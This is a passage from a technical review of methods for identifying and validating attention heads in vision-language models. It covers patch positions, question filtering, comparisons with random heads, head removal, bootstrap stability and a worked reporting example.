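*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi et al., 2026) reports such a difference in Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting questions. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer positions from reading the image did not reduce accuracy, as long as the question positions could read it. When the model reasoned first, the same blocking reduced accuracy, but the loss was small when blocking began after 64 tokens of the reply. In separate tests, supplying the objects' colours as text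 removed the loss, while a description without the colours did not.

A route found for a one-word answer may therefore be incomplete for a longer reply to the same question. Osaka and colleagues also caution that unchanged accuracy does not show that the model does not use image information, because another path may compensate.

### Questions that use both routes

The recognition result is also limited because the paired drawings differed in the shape but not in its location. If the states at the question's words carried only that location, they could be swapped between the drawings without changing the answer. The experiment shows that the model does not take the shape's identity from those words, but the last position could still use them to locate the shape.

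Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues found this division of work in Qwen3-VL-8B (*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 2026). They showed the model a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" Each pair of runs differed in both picture and question. They arranged the letters so that copying the location, the final answer, the requested shape or the layout would each produce a different answer.

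At the word "star", 16 attention heads in layers 15–21 matched the request to a panel. Copying their outputs from the other run made the model read the letter at that run's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19–23, carried the location from the question's words to the last position, and a further group then read the letter from the image positions.

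Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar sequence in Qwen2-VL-7B using questions about coloured squares. Patching the last position in layers 20–22 transferred which square to read, and patching it from layer 23 onwards transferred the colour. Salazar and colleagues classify this task as recognition by the direct route, which describes how the colour reaches the answer but not how the model selects the square. Because they patched whole groups of positions, they could not identify the heads responsible for either step.

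## Checking a reported set of heads

### The patched position

Whether a researcher finds any heads can depend on the position they patched. In LLaVA, the largest head effect at the answer word was 0.016, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by under 2%. The largest at the marker for the assistant's turn was 0.4, which raises those odds by about 49%. Golovanevsky and colleagues counted six universal heads at the marker and none at the answer word.

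They took the empty result as a sign that self-attention does little to connect the answer word with the image. However, patching one word leaves every other word corrupted, so a small effect there is weak evidence about the other words in the question. They also patched BLIP at the answer word and LLaVA at the marker, so their comparison of the two models' heads is partly a comparison of two positions.

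It is safer to patch the answer words, the rest of the question and the last position separately. If a study averages over positions, it should leave out positions that must score 0. When the prompt changes only at the last of ten tokens, including the other nine makes the effect look a tenth of its size. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues omit these positions and check for each model which examples allow patching a single token.

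### The questions that remain after filtering

Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP only on questions it had answered correctly, so their SVO-Probes results cover about one question in six. BLIP did better on the other two datasets, answering correctly for 44.6% of MIT-States questions and 66.1% of the faces.

The filter also selects examples by how BLIP words its answers. BLIP scored only 16.1% on SVO-Probes, where a model that guessed between the two options and copied its choice would score about 50%, so many of BLIP's errors there were probably answers that matched neither option exactly. The scoring rule counts a different verb ending or capital letter as an error, even if the model recognised the picture. For the faces, the filter removed two of the seven emotions entirely, leaving only the five that BLIP identified correctly.

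The paper describes this filter for BLIP but not for LLaVA. If LLaVA was given the questions that BLIP answered correctly, it may have answered some of them wrong in the clean runs. A researcher repeating the study could instead keep every question with a positive clean logit difference and check whether the same heads appear in this larger sample.

The order of the options matters mainly for prompt corruption. Suppose a head always copies the first option, whatever the picture shows. Replacing "happy or angry" with "sad or scared" changes its output, and patching restores "happy". For a happy face, this raises the logit difference by, say, 0.2. If the question says "angry or happy", the same patch restores "angry" and lowers the difference by 0.2. With 250 questions in each order, the effects cancel, whereas with "happy" always first, the head would seem to recognise happiness. (Under image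 corruption, such a head has the same output in both runs and scores 0 in either order.)

Balancing the order hides this head. Reporting the results for each half separately would reveal it and show whether the filter kept easier questions in one half than in the other.

### Comparing the heads with random ones

Golovanevsky and colleagues guard against chance findings by requiring a head to pass on three datasets, but they report no comparison with random heads.

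Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compares a chosen set of heads with random sets. Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on a word-copying task, chose the five with the largest effects on half of the 200 examples, and measured them again on the other half. Removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five. The same-layer comparison is fairer because a head's layer affects the result, and it required no extra model runs because Huang had already measured every head.

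#### Why one random set is not enough

Kadir and Sonntag tested groups of 100 heads together in Qwen3-VL-8B, having selected the heads by attention, without patching. They made 12 lists by varying the images, the type of question and the positions whose attention they measured, and they tested each list in two ways.

The first test was steering. The model saw a grid of four photographs, and Kadir and Sonntag added a number β to the listed heads' attention scores for one photograph and subtracted β for the others. The steering score is

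P(right answer, steered to the right photograph) − P(right answer, steered to a wrong one)

With β = 10,000, no list steered significantly better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a list with only one of them could make the same list look excellent or useless. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set.

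This result may apply only to strong steering. A β of 10,000 forces all of a head's attention onto the chosen photograph, whatever the head normally attends to. A β of 3 multiplies the unnormalised weights by about 20 for the chosen photograph and divides them by about 20 for the others. In a pilot with a β of 3, two of the lists scored 0.87 and 0.79, each higher than all five random sets it was tested against, but five sets are too few to settle the question.

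In their second test, Kadir and Sonntag checked whether the listed heads were necessary. They blocked these heads from attending to the image while the model answered a four-option question about a photograph. They measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped, then subtracted the drop when the photograph showed something else.

| Heads blocked from attending to the image | Necessity score |
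|---|---|
| Chosen by attention from the question's words ("Find the truck") | 0.116 and 0.126 |
| Chosen by attention from the last position | −0.009 to 0.002 |
| The 100 heads with the most attention on the image | −0.002 |
| Sets built to cause general damage | −0.001 to 0.025 |
| 250 random sets from the same layers | about 0 on average, standard deviation 0.007 |

The two scores in the first row are for the list of heads made with comic strips and the list made with photographs. Each score is higher than those of all 250 of its random sets. The model therefore relies on these heads more than on others in the same layers, and high attention to the image poorly predicts which heads it relies on.

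The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the reported list, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, p cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. After correcting for 12 lists, the lowest possible p is 12/21, or 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag therefore used 250 random sets for the two strongest lists, which lowered the corrected value to 12/251, or 0.048.

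They also blocked the heads at only some positions. For the list with a score of 0.126, blocking at the question and option words gave 0.140, and blocking at the last position gave 0.000. A study that patches only the last position could miss heads like these.

The steering result and the overlap figures given earlier may not hold for heads chosen by patching, because patching already selects heads for their effect on the answer. Kadir and Sonntag name activation patching as a possible extension of their work. Many random sets are still needed for comparison, since changing any large group of heads can alter the answer. A direct check would patch all the reported heads together on new questions and do the same with each of 250 random sets from the same layers. In LLaVA-1.5, that takes about a quarter as many patched runs per question as patching all 1,024 heads individually.

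### Removing the heads

Removal tests whether the model needs the heads when it processes an ordinary, uncorrupted input. The first thing to check is that the code removes the right thing. An attention layer joins the outputs z of its n heads and multiplies them by a matrix W_O:

attention output = [z₁, z₂, …, zₙ] W_O

To remove head 2, the researcher must set its output, z₂, to zero before multiplying by the output matrix. After the multiplication, every part of the result mixes all the heads, so zeroing a slice removes a little of each. Huang found this error in existing code. The incorrect and correct versions shared none of their top five heads, and the head effects they measured had a correlation of only 0.057. Patching a slice of the mixed output would fail for the same reason.

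Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) describes a similar problem with yes/no questions, where accuracy approaches chance as the number of images grows, even before any head is removed. The logit difference can still change in such cases.

The choice of task can reverse the conclusion. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) removed the PaliGemma heads that attended most to the image. When they removed 5, 10 and 20 heads, the share of captions rated accurate fell from 83% to 81%, 78% and 66%, while the share of questions answered correctly went from 68% to 72%, 72% and 68%. They report no comparison with random heads and used only 100–200 examples, so a change of 4 points is four to eight answers. Their method section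 lists different numbers of removed heads (5, 20 and 50).

When Jiang and colleagues removed the heads that made models accept false premises, they compared the effect with that of removing five random sets of heads. They drew the random sets from the whole network, but the selected heads were mostly in middle and late layers, so sets from the same layers would have been a stricter control. A more convincing result is that removing the heads they had identified by patching as resisting false premises increased the rate of false answers. General damage to the model would be unlikely to lower this rate when one group is removed and raise it when the other is removed.

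They also tested the heads on kinds of questions not used to find them. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing heads found with questions about objects cut the rate of false answers about attributes from 65.4% to 33.0%. In Qwen3-VL, removing heads found the same way cut the rate of false answers about relations only from 58.8% to 55.5%.

A comparison with random heads can leave another explanation open. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) retrained 32 selected heads instead of removing them. Afterward, 10% of captions mentioned an absent object. When they gave random heads from the same layers the same training, the share was 40%, no better than the original model. But in their main test, retraining the selected heads also shortened captions from 61 to 28 words. They do not give the caption length for the random heads, so some of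 the difference may come from shorter captions.

Setting a head's output to zero also creates a state that never occurred in training, as Huang acknowledges. Replacing the output with its average, or with the head's output on another question, is less disruptive.

### Repeating the selection on resampled data

A list of heads should change little when the researcher draws a new sample of questions. The usual test is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and selects the heads again. The overlap between two lists is again the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either list.

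Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for circuits in three small language models. The average overlap was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. One reason for the lower overlap may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original examples, and the rest are repeats. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two lists of 20 heads would need to share at least 18 to reach that overlap.

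Lists of directly patched heads could be more stable than their circuits, which consist of connections between components, scored with gradient estimates. The estimates added a lot of noise, but a connection's effect in GPT-2 small still varied between prompts when measured exactly, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. If heads varied as much, the average over 500 questions would have a standard error of about 2% of its value. Strong heads would then stay on the list, but those near the cutoff would make the list for some samples of questions and not for others.

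Rewording can matter more than one would expect from the 0.799. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports two groups of prompt templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues did not reword that task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. A researcher who mixes templates may therefore get a stable average list of heads that describes neither group well. Resampling within each template first avoids this.

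Stability alone does not validate a reported set of heads. Kadir and Sonntag's lists from the last position were almost identical in both halves of the data, but blocking those heads from attending to the image had no measurable effect on the answers.

Resampling directly patched heads takes almost no computing time if the researcher has saved every head's effect on every question. Without those records, each of the 100 resamples would require repeating an experiment that took Golovanevsky and colleagues at least 90 hours for LLaVA.

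### What to report

For each contrast, a paper should report both inputs, the total effect, the patched position, the direction of patching, the metric and the controls. In this invented example, both contrasts start from the same photograph of a red mug beside a blue plate, with the question "What colour is the mug?"

| | Image corruption | Prompt corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Mug recoloured blue, same question | Same photograph, "What colour is the plate?" |
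| Questions used | 400 of 620, answered correctly in all three runs | The same 400 |
| Clean and corrupted logit difference ("red" minus "blue") | 4.0 and −3.6 | 4.0 and −2.8 |
| Total effect | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Patched position | Last position | Last position |
| Heads selected on the first 200 questions | 14 | 11 |
| Metric | Average effect divided by average total effect | The same |
| Score for the whole set on the other 200, denoising / noising | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 |
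| Highest denoising score among 250 random sets from the same layers | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Clean logit difference after replacing the set with average outputs | 2.1 (random sets: 3.8) | 2.6 (random sets: 3.8) |
| Average overlap in 100 bootstrap samples | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Both sets restore far more than any random set, so each has a real effect as a group. The overlap of 0.68 means some of the 11 heads found with prompt corruption might not appear in a new sample. Reporting the share of resamples that selected each head would show which ones.
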